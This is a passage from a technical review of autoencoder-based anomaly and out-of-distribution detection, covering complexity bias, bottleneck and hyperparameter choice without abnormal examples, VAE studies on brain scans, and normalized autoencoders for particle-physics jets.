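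Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, call this the complexity bias and test for it by swapping the familiar and unfamiliar data. Their images show jets, sprays of particles from collisions. A model trained on simple jets detected complex ones with an AUROC of 91.2, but a model trained on complex jets reached only 36.5 on simple ones. If a score did not depend on the training data at all, swapping the roles would only reverse the ranking, and the two AUROCs would add up to 100. Perfect detection in both directions would give 200. Finke and colleagues treat the excess over 100, here about 28, as a measure of what the model has learned about its training data.

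For CIFAR10 and house numbers, the plain autoencoder's two scores add up to 102.6, so training made almost no difference to the ranking. Its score of 99.4 came almost entirely from CIFAR10 photographs being busier. With four layers and 2,000 stored vectors, the sum is 122.4, so the setting with the lowest autoencoder score on house numbers against CIFAR10 was the least biased on this pair.

A similar bias affects models that estimate how probable an image is. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, trained one such model, Glow, on a single complex CIFAR10 image. It still rated simple images as more probable, and its ranking of the test images correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with that of a Glow model trained on the full dataset. These results concern probability estimates, not reconstruction errors, but they suggest that a network can favour simple images without having seen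 many of them. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) compared several OOD scores within CIFAR10 and found that all except its own depended strongly on the image's compressed PNG size.

### Why reversing the alarm does not help

Flagging low errors instead of high ones would raise the CIFAR10 model's score on house numbers. But the same model may also receive faces, which tend to have larger errors than its familiar photographs, and the change would lower its score on those from 75.3 to 24.7. The user has to choose between the two rules from the errors on familiar images, which are the same whether the model later receives house numbers or faces.

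The two-sided alarm in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* flags both unusually low and unusually high errors, which avoids having to choose between them. With 5 per cent false alarms split evenly, it flags an input only if its error is below the 2.5th percentile of familiar errors or above the 97.5th. An AUROC of 75.3 means that a face's error is, on average, larger than 75.3 per cent of familiar errors, so this alarm would probably miss most faces. A house number's error is, on average, larger than 3.2 per cent of familiar errors, just above the lower threshold, so the alarm could miss some house numbers too.

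Graham and colleagues tested a two-sided rule on Glow, scoring each image by how far its log-probability was from the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR10, the rule raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 6.1 to 88.6. It lowered the AUROC for detecting faces from 52.3 to 40.3, because the faces' log-probabilities were often closer to the average than those of the CIFAR10 images.

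### Adding the distance between codes

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tried to catch unfamiliar inputs with small errors by also checking whether their codes are unusual. Their score for an input x with code z is

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\,D_M(z) + \beta\,\ell(x,\hat{x}), \qquad D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

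Here ℓ is the reconstruction error, μ is the average training code, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training codes, which gives how much each value varies and how the values vary together. D_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a one-value code is the number of standard deviations between z and the average. If the training codes in the thermometer example average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, the overheated tank's code of about 141 has a distance of about 101, so the combined score detects it.

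The weights α and β put the two parts on a common scale. Each weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of its part on held-out familiar data, so setting them requires no unfamiliar examples.

Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on single MNIST digits with ten code sizes, from 2 to 798 values. For models trained on 2s, the AUROC of the error alone fell from 90.0 with four values to 69.6 with 64, while the combined score stayed between 91.8 and 93.8. With 798 values, the combined score dropped to 59.9, while the error alone scored 65.2. The combined score worked over a wider range of code sizes, but it still depended on the choice of size. For models trained on 1s, the error alone scored at least 99.8 at every size. The complexity bias may explain this, since a 1 is usually a single stroke and most other digits are more complicated.

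On the fifteen pairs, Graham and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score had the best average rank of the three autoencoder methods. With three layers, it improved on the plain error by 19.9 points on clothes against digits (to 94.9) and by 22.1 points on faces against CIFAR10 (to 64.2). On CIFAR10 against house numbers, the result rose only from 3.2 to 4.5, or to 6.8 with a fourth layer. This suggests that the codes of house numbers lie too close to the average CIFAR10 code for distance from that average to distinguish them.

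### Autoencoders without a bottleneck

These methods are all based on the assumption that an autoencoder needs a bottleneck. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) suggests an ideal size for it, because detection should work best when the code has exactly as many values as are needed to describe the familiar data.

In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) dispute this. They removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as large as the input, by adding skip connections, or by doing both. Skip connections carry the output of an encoder layer directly to the matching decoder layer, so information can bypass the code. The experiments covered plain, variational and Bayesian autoencoders, the last of which average the error over several versions of the network. The test data were two of the pairs that Graham's group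 also used, eight tables of numerical data, and sensor readings from a hydraulic test rig and a metal forge.

| Design | CIFAR10 / SVHN, plain autoencoder | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST, plain autoencoder | Average over all models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small code | 68.6 | 98.6 | 82.5 |
| Small code, skip connections | 81.6 | 91.2 | 86.6 |
| Large code | 69.2 | 97.6 | 83.5 |
| Large code, skip connections | 82.0 | 85.8 | 86.7 |

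A group of Bayesian autoencoders with a small code and skip connections had the best result on CIFAR10 against house numbers, 84.9, while the best design with a bottleneck scored 69.6. (The paper's abstract gives 85.7 as the best result, but no model in its results reached that.) The networks with skip connections had evidently not learned to copy everything. Yong and Brintrup suggest that non-linear layers and the usual training procedure make exact copying hard to learn.

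Skip connections produced nearly all of the average gain, adding 4.1 points, while a larger code added 1.0. On images, enlarging the code did not remove the bottleneck, because the layers on either side of it had only 100 units. Without skip connections, all information still had to pass through 100 values. The numerical tables are a better test of a larger code because the surrounding layers had four times as many units as the input. There the larger code raised the plain autoencoder's average from 81.9 to 83.3.

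These results undermine the claim that an autoencoder needs a bottleneck to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but they leave the tuning problem unsolved. Skip connections helped the plain autoencoder by 13 points on CIFAR10 against house numbers and hurt it by 7 on clothes against digits. A user who has no out-of-distribution examples to tune on now has to decide whether to use a bottleneck, as well as how tight to make it.

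The two studies also got different results for a plain autoencoder with a small code. On CIFAR10 against house numbers, Yong and Brintrup measured an AUROC of 68.6 and Graham and colleagues measured 3.2, so a score near 3 is not inevitable for autoencoders on this pair. The networks differed in their layers and in how they normalized the signals between layers, and neither study tested which difference matters.

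### How far the sweep reaches

Graham and colleagues tried only two code sizes for the plain autoencoder, and adding a fourth layer to shrink the code also made the network deeper. The three-layer version's code may have been larger than the image. If each layer halved the image's height and width, as in the design by Gong and colleagues, a colour image of 3,072 values would have had a code of 4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096 values. Graham and colleagues also give only one score per setting and don't report how much it would vary if they trained the network again.

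The images in the sweep were small, and the failures were less severe on larger ones. Graham and colleagues also trained models on six kinds of medical image, such as hand X-rays and head CT scans, and tested each model against the other five kinds. At 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 pixels, the plain autoencoder never scored below 89.5, though the memory version fell to 58.1 on head scans. Graham and colleagues did not vary the autoencoders' bottlenecks on these images.

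Cai and colleagues ran a finer sweep on four medical datasets, with eight code sizes from 1 to 128 values. A four-value code was best for both sets of chest X-rays. On one of them it scored 72.9, against 60.5 for a 128-value code. On a set of brain tumour scans, however, it scored 70.8, against 87.1 for a 32-value code. In a separate test on chest X-rays, reconstruction errors stopped falling once the code exceeded 512 values, half the width of the layers around it, but they stayed higher on abnormal images than on normal ones. The network therefore did not copy everything even with these very large codes, though much smaller codes detected anomalies better.

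## Brain scans: choosing settings without examples of what is abnormal

Cai and colleagues tested a range of code sizes and found that the best one varied from 4 to 32 values, depending on the dataset. They needed labelled scans of disease to find it. A hospital that has only healthy brain scans can't choose its autoencoder's code size this way, or any other setting, including the depth of the network and the length of training. It can compare models by their reconstruction error on held-out healthy scans, but not by the difference in error between healthy and diseased scans.

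Suppose model A has an average error of 1.0 on healthy scans and 1.1 on diseased ones, while model B has 1.3 and 2.0. If errors vary by about 0.2 from scan to scan, B is a much better detector than A, but a user with only healthy scans would choose A because its error on them is lower.

The choice of settings can greatly affect performance. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2022), changing the settings of one type of deep autoencoder changed its performance by a factor of up to 37. *MacrOData* (2026), a benchmark of thousands of tabular datasets, found that deep detectors could not compete with simpler ones, mainly because of this sensitivity. Even a plain autoencoder can perform very differently in different studies. In *MedIAnomaly* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.4 for a plain autoencoder on OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, while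 earlier work had reported 83.0.

### A variational autoencoder for healthy brains

Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied the problem on FDG PET scans, which map how much glucose each part of the brain takes up. Alzheimer's disease lowers uptake in some regions. They trained on 545 scans from 302 healthy people and kept two test sets, one from 50 healthy people and one from 50 patients.

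Their models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each of the d values in the code, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Training minimizes

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

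The second term penalizes informative codes. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the decoder receives pure noise. A code value with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the decoder much more information about the scan, but adds about 3.8 to the sum. Raising the weight β strengthens the penalty, which tightens the bottleneck without changing the number of code values. It also makes the decoder smoother, because the decoder must produce a good reconstruction from any code near the mean. When the trained model reconstructs a new scan, it uses the means and adds no noise.

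Senellart and colleagues trained models with β at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and codes of 20, 64 and 256 values, using five random seeds for each of the 12 combinations.

To measure detection, the group needed to know which parts of a scan were abnormal and how the brain would have looked without the disease. Real patients' scans can't show the latter, so the group altered healthy test scans to imitate the reduced uptake of Alzheimer's disease, at two severities. They could then compare the reconstruction of each altered scan with the healthy original. A good detector should produce a reconstruction close to that original, so that subtracting it from the input leaves only the simulated disease.

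They also evaluated the maps of abnormal voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Each voxel's score was the difference between input and reconstruction, relative to how much that difference varies among healthy scans. They measured the resulting ranking by average precision, which is the share of correct detections so far, averaged from the highest-scoring voxel down. A perfect ranking gets 100.

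### The most accurate model was the worst detector

Across the 12 models, looser bottlenecks gave better reconstructions of healthy scans but worse detection. The table gives results for models with 64-value codes, including two variants the group designed to reduce this trade-off. Errors are in thousandths.

| Model | Error on healthy scans | Milder disease: error against healthy original | Milder disease: average precision | Severe disease: average precision |
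|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 48 | 79 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 51 | 81 |
| β = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 53 | 80 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 56 | 82 |
| β = 30, cyclical | 1.20 | 1.61 | 56 | 83 |
| β = 50, cyclical | 1.22 | 1.64 | 56 | 83 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.57 | 56 | 85 |

A user who picked β for the lowest reconstruction error on healthy scans would choose β = 1, which had the lowest average precision at both severities. Yet raising β did not bring the reconstructions of altered scans closer to their healthy originals. With the milder disease, the error between the two rose slightly, from 1.66 to 1.72. Senellart and colleagues also divide this error by the error on healthy scans, and the ratio should be close to 1. It improved from 1.48 to 1.37, but only because the error on healthy scans rose faster.

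The two variants brought the reconstructions closer to the originals. In the cyclical version, β rises from 0 to its maximum and drops back to 0 three times during training. The network can learn accurate reconstructions while β is low and a more orderly code while it is high. The Sparse VAE makes the noise in each code value proportional to the size of its mean (σ² = αμ²) and learns a separate α for each value. The penalty is smaller when α is large, so if a code value contributes little to the reconstruction, its noise grows and the decoder learns to rely on it less.

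Senellart and colleagues set the starting α of the Sparse VAE as high as they could while keeping its error on healthy scans similar to that of a baseline model. A hospital could apply this rule with healthy scans alone if it knew how much error to accept. But they took that level from the baseline with β = 10 and 64 values, which they had chosen as a compromise after seeing how all 12 models did on the simulated disease.

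### Thirty seeds and fifty patients

Results also vary with the random seed. Senellart and colleagues trained the baseline model with 30 seeds, and its average precision on the milder disease had a standard deviation of 3.3, about as large as the gain from raising β from 1 to 10. The Sparse VAE varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Someone who trains each candidate once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better setting.

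To explain the spread, the group fitted one normal distribution to the codes of healthy scans and another to the codes of altered scans. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the two, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. This distance was at least ten times the distance between the codes of two sets of healthy scans. The seeds with the smallest distance between healthy and altered codes tended to give the healthiest-looking reconstructions of altered scans.

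The Mahalanobis score of Denouden and colleagues works best when unfamiliar inputs have unusual codes, but an anomaly map is most accurate when a diseased brain gets nearly the same code as its healthy version, because the decoder then reconstructs the healthy version. An unusual code can distort the reconstruction elsewhere in the brain, which puts errors in healthy tissue. A user with only healthy scans cannot choose settings by the distance between diseased and healthy codes, because computing it requires abnormal scans.

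The models performed almost equally well on real patients. The group scored each scan by averaging its voxel scores, then tested how well these scores separated the 50 patients from the 50 healthy people. Every model had an AUROC between 80.6 and 81. Averaging over the whole brain may hide improvements in individual regions, or the simulated disease may differ from the real one in ways that matter. Nobody had marked the affected voxels in the patients' scans, so it is impossible to tell from this test which explanation is right. The trade-off is clear for simulated disease, but there is no evidence yet that a better choice of model would have helped with these patients.

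### How much information the code should hold

Cai and colleagues propose a theoretical answer to how tight the bottleneck should be. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan with a lesion added. Their theory uses entropy H, the average number of bits needed to identify one item from a source, and mutual information I, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. With X_n for a healthy scan, X_a for an abnormal one and Z for the code, an ideal autoencoder satisfies

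$$I(X_n; Z) = H(X_n), \qquad I(X_a; Z) = H(X_n)$$

The first condition means that the code captures everything about a healthy scan. The second means that the code of an abnormal scan captures the scan's healthy part and nothing about the lesion. Minimizing the error on healthy scans promotes only the first condition. Cai and colleagues conclude that the designer should also reduce the code's entropy until it matches the entropy of healthy scans.

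Suppose there were only eight possible healthy brains, all equally likely. Identifying one takes three bits. A four-bit code would have a spare bit that could record whether there is a lesion, but a three-bit code would not, and its decoder could be limited to the eight healthy brains. Matching the code's length to the entropy, here three bits, therefore keeps the lesion out of the reconstruction, but the lesion could still cause the encoder to choose the wrong healthy brain.

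In practice, Cai and colleagues adjusted the latent dimension, which limits the entropy only indirectly because each code value is a real number and can carry many bits. Brain MRI scans needed larger codes than chest X-rays. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety among healthy MRI images, which include slices from different heights in the head. This fits the theory, but they found the best dimensions from the test results, a method they call undesirable. They leave estimating the entropy of healthy scans to future work.

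Using test results to choose the dimension also affects the comparison with other methods. On all four datasets, the plain autoencoder with its best dimension had a higher AUROC than a VAE, a memory autoencoder and a model trained to fill in missing regions, but those three always used a code of 16 values. On one set of chest X-rays, the plain autoencoder scored 67.5 with 16 values, below the memory autoencoder's 69.6. Its best dimension, which had to be chosen using labels, raised its score to 72.9.

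The best dimension can also depend on the task. On one of the brain datasets, 16 values were best for recognising which images contained a tumour. For marking the tumour's pixels, 8 values gave the highest average precision, 36.1 against 33.2 with 16, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure that 8 is better.

### Choosing from the scores on unlabelled data

A user in the contaminated setting has more information, because the scores include those of anomalies, although nobody knows which ones they are. An internal measure is meant to evaluate a detector from such scores without labels.

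*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven families of selection methods on 39 datasets. For each dataset, the methods picked from 297 models, each of which was one of eight detection algorithms with particular settings. None of the eight was an autoencoder, but the selection methods mainly use the models' outlier scores, so they could also be applied to autoencoders.

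Some of the measures evaluate each model on its own. The Xie–Beni index, for example, splits a model's scores into a high group and a low group, and is best when the groups are compact relative to the distance between them. But a detector that assigned 0 or 1 to each input at random would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues gave the index the true number of anomalies, which a user would not have. The models chosen with it still had a mean average precision of only 35.4, compared with 34.2 for a random choice, and the difference was not statistically significant. None of the other stand-alone measures did significantly better than random choice either.

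Consensus measures instead score models higher the more they agree with the rest of the pool. Model centrality picks the model whose ranking of the inputs is most similar on average to the other models' rankings. The consensus measures were significantly better than random choice, and the best version of model centrality reached a mean of 40.4. However, a single isolation forest with random settings reached 39.9. This older detector splits the data at random and treats inputs that need few splits to isolate as anomalies. It is quick to train, so there was little reason to train 297 models and pick one by consensus. The pool usually contained much better models, since the isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best model on each dataset.

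Consensus also fails when most of the models make the same mistake. In the sweep by Graham and colleagues, every autoencoder trained on CIFAR10 tended to give images of house numbers lower errors than CIFAR10 photographs, so a vote among them would have confirmed the wrong ranking.

### Averaging over settings

A user can also avoid choosing settings by combining models. In 2022, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu proposed ROBOD, a "hyper-ensemble" that trains autoencoders with different settings and aggregates their scores. In *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ROBOD with single autoencoders and with their own method, EntropyStop. They used three tables of numerical data and two versions of MNIST, each with one digit as the familiar class. All five training sets contained anomalies. The table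 gives the AUROC and its standard deviation across settings.

| Dataset | Single autoencoder | ROBOD | Autoencoder with EntropyStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 87.8 ± 12.3 | 91.9 ± 2.8 | 94.4 ± 0.9 |
| Letter | 79.9 ± 9.1 | 81.5 ± 3.7 | 83.8 ± 3.2 |
| Vowels | 82.4 ± 10.1 | 87.2 ± 3.4 | 90.2 ± 3.3 |
| MNIST, digit 3 | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | 75.8 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 0.9 |

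On the numerical tables, ROBOD raised the average result and made a bad result much less likely. On the digits, the settings had made little difference in the first place. ROBOD took four to five times as long to train as one autoencoder.

Averaging does not require anomalies in the training data, so a hospital with only healthy scans could use it too. Averaging over seeds should also reduce the kind of variation that Senellart and colleagues saw. But like consensus, it cannot correct an error that all the models share.

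### Stopping before the anomalies are learned

The length of training is another setting to choose. Senellart and colleagues cite work on brain MRI by Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2025), who found that models from early in training detected anomalies better than fully trained ones, although they reconstructed scans less well. The poorer reconstructions may look quite unlike the patient's brain, which can make the anomaly map harder to interpret.

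EntropyStop tries to find the right moment to stop in the contaminated setting. Familiar inputs outnumber anomalies and resemble one another, so training usually reduces their errors first. The anomalies' errors fall later. EntropyStop follows this through the entropy of the errors on a sample of the training data:

1. Divide each input's error by the sum of all the errors, which gives shares p₁, …, p_n that add up to 1.
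2. Compute the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all the shares are equal.
3. Repeat this after every training step, and stop when the entropy has not clearly fallen for a set number of steps.
4. Go back to the network with the lowest entropy.

If four familiar inputs and one anomaly all start with an error of 1, the entropy of their errors is 1.61. When the familiar errors have fallen to 0.1 and the anomaly's is still 1, the entropy is 0.99. If the network then learns to reconstruct the anomaly too, and its error falls to 0.1, the entropy returns to 1.61. The entropy is lowest when the anomaly's error is largest relative to the familiar errors.

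On the three numerical tables, EntropyStop had a higher AUROC than both ROBOD and the fully trained autoencoders, and it took 15 to 39 per cent as long to train as a single autoencoder. The user still has to set the learning rate and how long to wait for the entropy to fall further, and both choices depend on the shape of the entropy curve.

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on 19 datasets with artificial anomalies. It helped when the anomalies formed clusters of their own or were scattered widely. It did not reliably help with local anomalies, which lie just outside the familiar data. Early disease in a brain scan may well be of this kind. When local anomalies made up 10 per cent of the inputs, the rise in AUROC from 89.1 to 90.1 was not significant, and at 40 per cent the AUROC fell from 91.0 to 90.0. The network learns these anomalies along with the familiar inputs because the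 two are so similar.

The mechanism depends on anomalies in the training data whose errors fall more slowly than the rest, so it can't work when the training data is clean. The entropy may still change as the network learns rare kinds of healthy scan, but its lowest point has no clear connection to disease.

### Learning the choice from earlier datasets

*Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (Ding, Zhao and Akoglu, 2024) uses labels from other datasets. Its method, HYPER, trains a validator on past datasets with labelled anomalies to predict a detector's AUROC from its settings, its scores and features of the data. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, produces autoencoders for many settings without training each one separately.

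For a new, unlabelled dataset, HYPER starts from settings that worked well in the past. It trains the hypernetwork on settings close to these, uses the validator to estimate how well each resulting autoencoder would detect anomalies, and moves to the settings with the best estimate. It repeats this until the predicted AUROC stops improving.

Ding and colleagues tested HYPER on 35 tables of numerical data, each time using 28 as past datasets and choosing settings for the other seven. They ranked each choice among the possible settings, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). HYPER's average rank was 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the strongest earlier method, 0.56 for random choice and 0.60 for the default settings of a popular software library. Preparing the validator took 22 hours, and each new dataset then took 14 minutes on average.

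The method depends on past datasets that resemble the new one. With a validator trained on MNIST digits, HYPER beat the average of random settings on all eight pairs of other MNIST digits. On five pairs from Fashion-MNIST, the same validator gave an average AUROC of 84.5, compared with 84.2 for random settings, and it did worse than random on three of the five. A hospital would therefore need labelled scans of other diseases, preferably from the same type of scanner. The experiments also assumed that the new dataset contains some anomalies. If it contained only healthy scans, the validator would receive scores unlike those it was trained on.

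### Choosing with clean data alone

Dai and Fan (2025), in *AutoUAD*, propose the expected anomaly gap, which measures how far the highest scores on the training data are from the bulk of the scores. A larger gap counts as better. Li, Sano and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, applied it to sensor data from conveyor-belt machines. They trained detectors on normal records from two machines and tested them on a third. They used the gap, computed from the top tenth of the training scores, to choose settings such as an autoencoder's latent dimension (8, 16 or 32).

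Li and colleagues had labelled faults from the two training machines but did not use them to choose settings, to avoid favouring detectors that find only known faults. They did not compare the chosen settings with the others, so the experiment does not show whether choosing by the gap gave good settings. With clean data, the highest scores belong to unusual normal inputs. Using the gap therefore relies on the assumption that a detector that singles out unusual healthy brains will also single out diseased ones. A healthy brain with a rare shape could produce a wide gap even in a model that reconstructs the signs of Alzheimer's disease perfectly and so fails to detect them.

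Another approach is to make stand-ins for the missing abnormal examples. In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection of Electric Vehicle Interior Sounds*, Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on spectrograms of healthy car-cabin sounds. These spectrograms are images that show how loud each frequency is at each motor speed. They created proxy anomalies by adding bright lines to held-out healthy spectrograms. Some lines ran along one motor speed, some along one frequency, and some followed a frequency that rises with motor speed, as the tones of rotating parts do. They then chose the model with the highest AUROC on these proxies.

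The candidates were 28 networks with one to seven blocks and 4 to 32 filters per block. The test used five types of fault that the group had synthesized from recordings, and experts confirmed that the faults sounded realistic.

| How the model was chosen | Blocks and filters | AUROC on all faults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on healthy sounds | 1 and 32 | 53 |
| Average of all 28 models | – | 74 |
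| Highest AUROC on proxy anomalies | 6 and 8 | 88 |
| Highest AUROC on the real test faults | 6 and 8 | 88 |

Choosing by error on healthy sounds was much worse than choosing at random, and it selected the network with the loosest bottleneck. Each block halves the height and width of the spectrogram, so if every block has the stated number of filters, the one-block network has a code eight times as large as its input. The six-block network has a code of 1,152 values for an input of about 590,000. Choosing by the proxies selected the same network as choosing by the test faults, and across the 28 networks, AUROC on the proxies correlated at 0.95 with AUROC on the faults.

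The best available network scored 97 or higher on three faults and 89 on a fourth, but only 60 on modulation, a faint pair of extra tones beside an existing one. A different network, with five blocks and four filters, scored 97 on the fourth fault.

The proxies also had an advantage that may not carry over to other tasks. Kunte and colleagues designed them from knowledge of how car sounds go wrong, and several of the synthesized faults also consist of added tones that follow the motor speed. If the real anomalies differ from the proxies, good results on the proxies are weaker evidence that the detector will work. For detectors that train on synthetic anomalies, *MedIAnomaly* describes a safeguard by Baugh and colleagues (2023), who use several kinds of synthetic anomaly for training and validation to estimate how well the detector handles kinds it has not seen, although all of them are still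 artificial.

Senellart's simulated Alzheimer's disease could serve as a proxy in the same way. A hospital using it would favour the Sparse VAE over β = 1, without needing any scans of patients. But the two models scored about the same on the 50 real patients.

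## Particle collisions: training autoencoders to rebuild only familiar data

An autoencoder's training never penalizes a low error on an unfamiliar input, and choosing better settings does not fix this. Some researchers have tried to fix it by changing what the autoencoder learns from. The main example comes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the collaboration that runs the accelerator's CMS detector trains an autoencoder to find signs of unknown particles.

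### A standard autoencoder at chance level

Some theories of dark matter predict that collisions at the LHC can produce semivisible jets, sprays of particles in which some pass through the detector unseen. The theories don't specify many properties of these jets, such as the share of invisible particles, so physicists cannot train a classifier on every possible version. An autoencoder trained on known jets could in principle detect any version of semivisible jets.

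The CMS researchers simulated both kinds of jet. For familiar data, they used 47,000 jets from collisions that produce top quarks. These are the known jets most like semivisible ones, partly because they can contain neutrinos, which also escape the detector. The researchers described each jet with eight numbers, including its width, mass and energy spread, because they expected new kinds of jet to differ in these features. The autoencoder had a code of six values between layers of ten units.

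The autoencoder's AUROC for detecting semivisible jets rose early in training, then fell back, and was close to 50 when its error on top-quark jets reached the minimum. The researchers tried the usual remedy, a smaller code, to check whether the original was too large. Codes of five, four, three and two values gave about the same results.

The ordinary loss cannot prevent this. Two networks with the same errors on the training jets have the same loss, even if only one of them rebuilds semivisible jets accurately.

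### Treating the error as an energy

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, proposed the normalized autoencoder, on which the CMS method builds. They borrow a formula from physics in which states with low energy are more probable, and use the reconstruction error E(x) as the energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)/T}\,dx$$

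T is a positive constant called the temperature. Ω is the sum of the numerator over all possible inputs, which makes the total probability 1. Training makes the familiar data as probable as possible. Because the total is fixed, a low error on unfamiliar inputs takes probability away from familiar ones.

Suppose only three images exist: a familiar image of the digit 4, an unfamiliar smudge and a patch of noise. Their reconstruction errors are 1, 1 and 6, and T is 1. The digit and the smudge then each have a probability of almost 50 per cent. If training raises the smudge's error to 4, the digit's probability rises to about 95 per cent, although its own error has not changed.

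The formula also rules out PCA's endless plane of zero error. In the thermometer example, the error is zero along the whole diagonal, so Ω is infinite and no probability distribution fits. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalized autoencoder whose code is at least as large as the input learns a normal distribution with the covariance of the data. The training readings then have an average error of T, while the overheated tank, whose code is about 101 standard deviations from the average, has an error of about 5,100T. An ordinary linear autoencoder with a code at least as large as the input would copy every input.

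For images or jets, Ω is too hard to compute, but training only needs to know how it changes with the network's weights. The model can estimate this from samples drawn from its own distribution p. The loss becomes

$$L = E_+ - E_-$$

where E₊ is the average error on training data and E₋ is the average error on the samples. Each training step works as follows:

1. Start from a set of points and move each one repeatedly towards lower error, using x ← x − λ∇E(x) + σe. Here ∇E(x) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, λ is the step size, e is fresh Gaussian noise and σ is its strength.
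2. Measure the errors of the resulting samples and of a batch of training data.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the errors on the data and raise those on the samples.

Samples tend to land in unfamiliar regions with low error, and step 3 then raises the error there. Samples also land on familiar inputs, but once the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two adjustments cancel out. After training, the detector no longer uses samples and, like an ordinary autoencoder, rebuilds each new input once and measures the error.

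### Where the samples start

The starting points matter because each training step allows only a few dozen moves, although a long enough chain would in theory reach every low-error region from any starting point. Yoon and colleagues tested several choices of starting point by training on nine MNIST digits and treating the tenth as unfamiliar, repeating this for each digit.

| Training method | Average AUROC |
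|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 67.7 |
| Normalized, samples start from training data | 67.9 |
| Normalized, samples continue from earlier samples | 68.2 |
| Normalized, samples start from decoded codes | 95.5 |

Samples that start from training data stay close to it and never reach a distant region of low error. The successful method first searches the code space for codes that decode to images with low errors, then continues the search in image space, starting from those images. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search as a check on a finished autoencoder. This method instead searches throughout training and adjusts the network in response to the results.

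The method also overcame much of the bias towards simple images. When the digit 1 was unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 13.1 to 91.9. For a model trained on CIFAR10, it rose from 17.5 to 92.0 on house numbers and from 65.5 to 88.7 on faces. High reconstruction error can therefore be used to flag unfamiliar inputs in both the digit and CIFAR10 experiments.

Detection still depended on the size of the code. With 9 as the unfamiliar digit, the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC peaked at 82.5 with an eight-value code and fell to 52.5 with 32 values. The normalized version scored above 82.5 with every size tested from 16 to 128 values, but only 72.3 with eight and 55.0 with four. Restricting codes to the surface of a sphere raised the AUROC from 66.2 to 95.7.

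Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using unfamiliar images from a different dataset than the test images. For the digits, they used plain grey squares, which any user could generate. For CIFAR10, they used MNIST digits.

Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2022), in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, brought the method to particle physics. They report that their autoencoder is the first to detect jets both simpler and more complex than those it was trained on, which addresses the complexity bias that Finke and colleagues measured.

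### Why training broke down

The loss E₊ − E₋ has no lower limit. Once the error on the data, E₊, is as low as it will go, the network can reduce the loss further only by raising the error on the samples, E₋. When the CMS researchers trained a normalized autoencoder on top-quark jets, both errors eventually grew without bound. Large errors have steep gradients, which made the sampling steps so large that the samples hit the edge of the allowed region and no longer represented the model's distribution. Yoon and colleagues had limited such growth by penalizing the samples' squared errors.

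The CMS researchers replaced the loss with log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is zero when the two errors are equal and positive otherwise. Training became more stable, and the AUROC rose until about the 4,000th pass through the data, then fell, although the loss stayed close to zero. The network had begun to rebuild inputs from a region larger than the one the familiar jets occupy, and the average error across that region was about the same as on the jets.

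For example, suppose two familiar jets have values of 1 and 2 for some feature, two model samples have values of 1 and 6, and all four have an error of 0.3. The difference between E₊ and E₋ is zero, so the loss does not show that the sample with a value of 6 is far from both familiar jets.

### Comparing positions instead of errors

The Wasserstein distance detects the misplaced sample because it compares positions. For two groups of n points, it is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing them:

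$$W = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\| x_i - x'_{\pi(i)} \right\|$$

Here the xᵢ are familiar jets, the x′ᵢ are model samples, and π assigns one sample to each jet. In the example, the best pairing matches 1 with 1 and 2 with 6, which gives a distance of 2.

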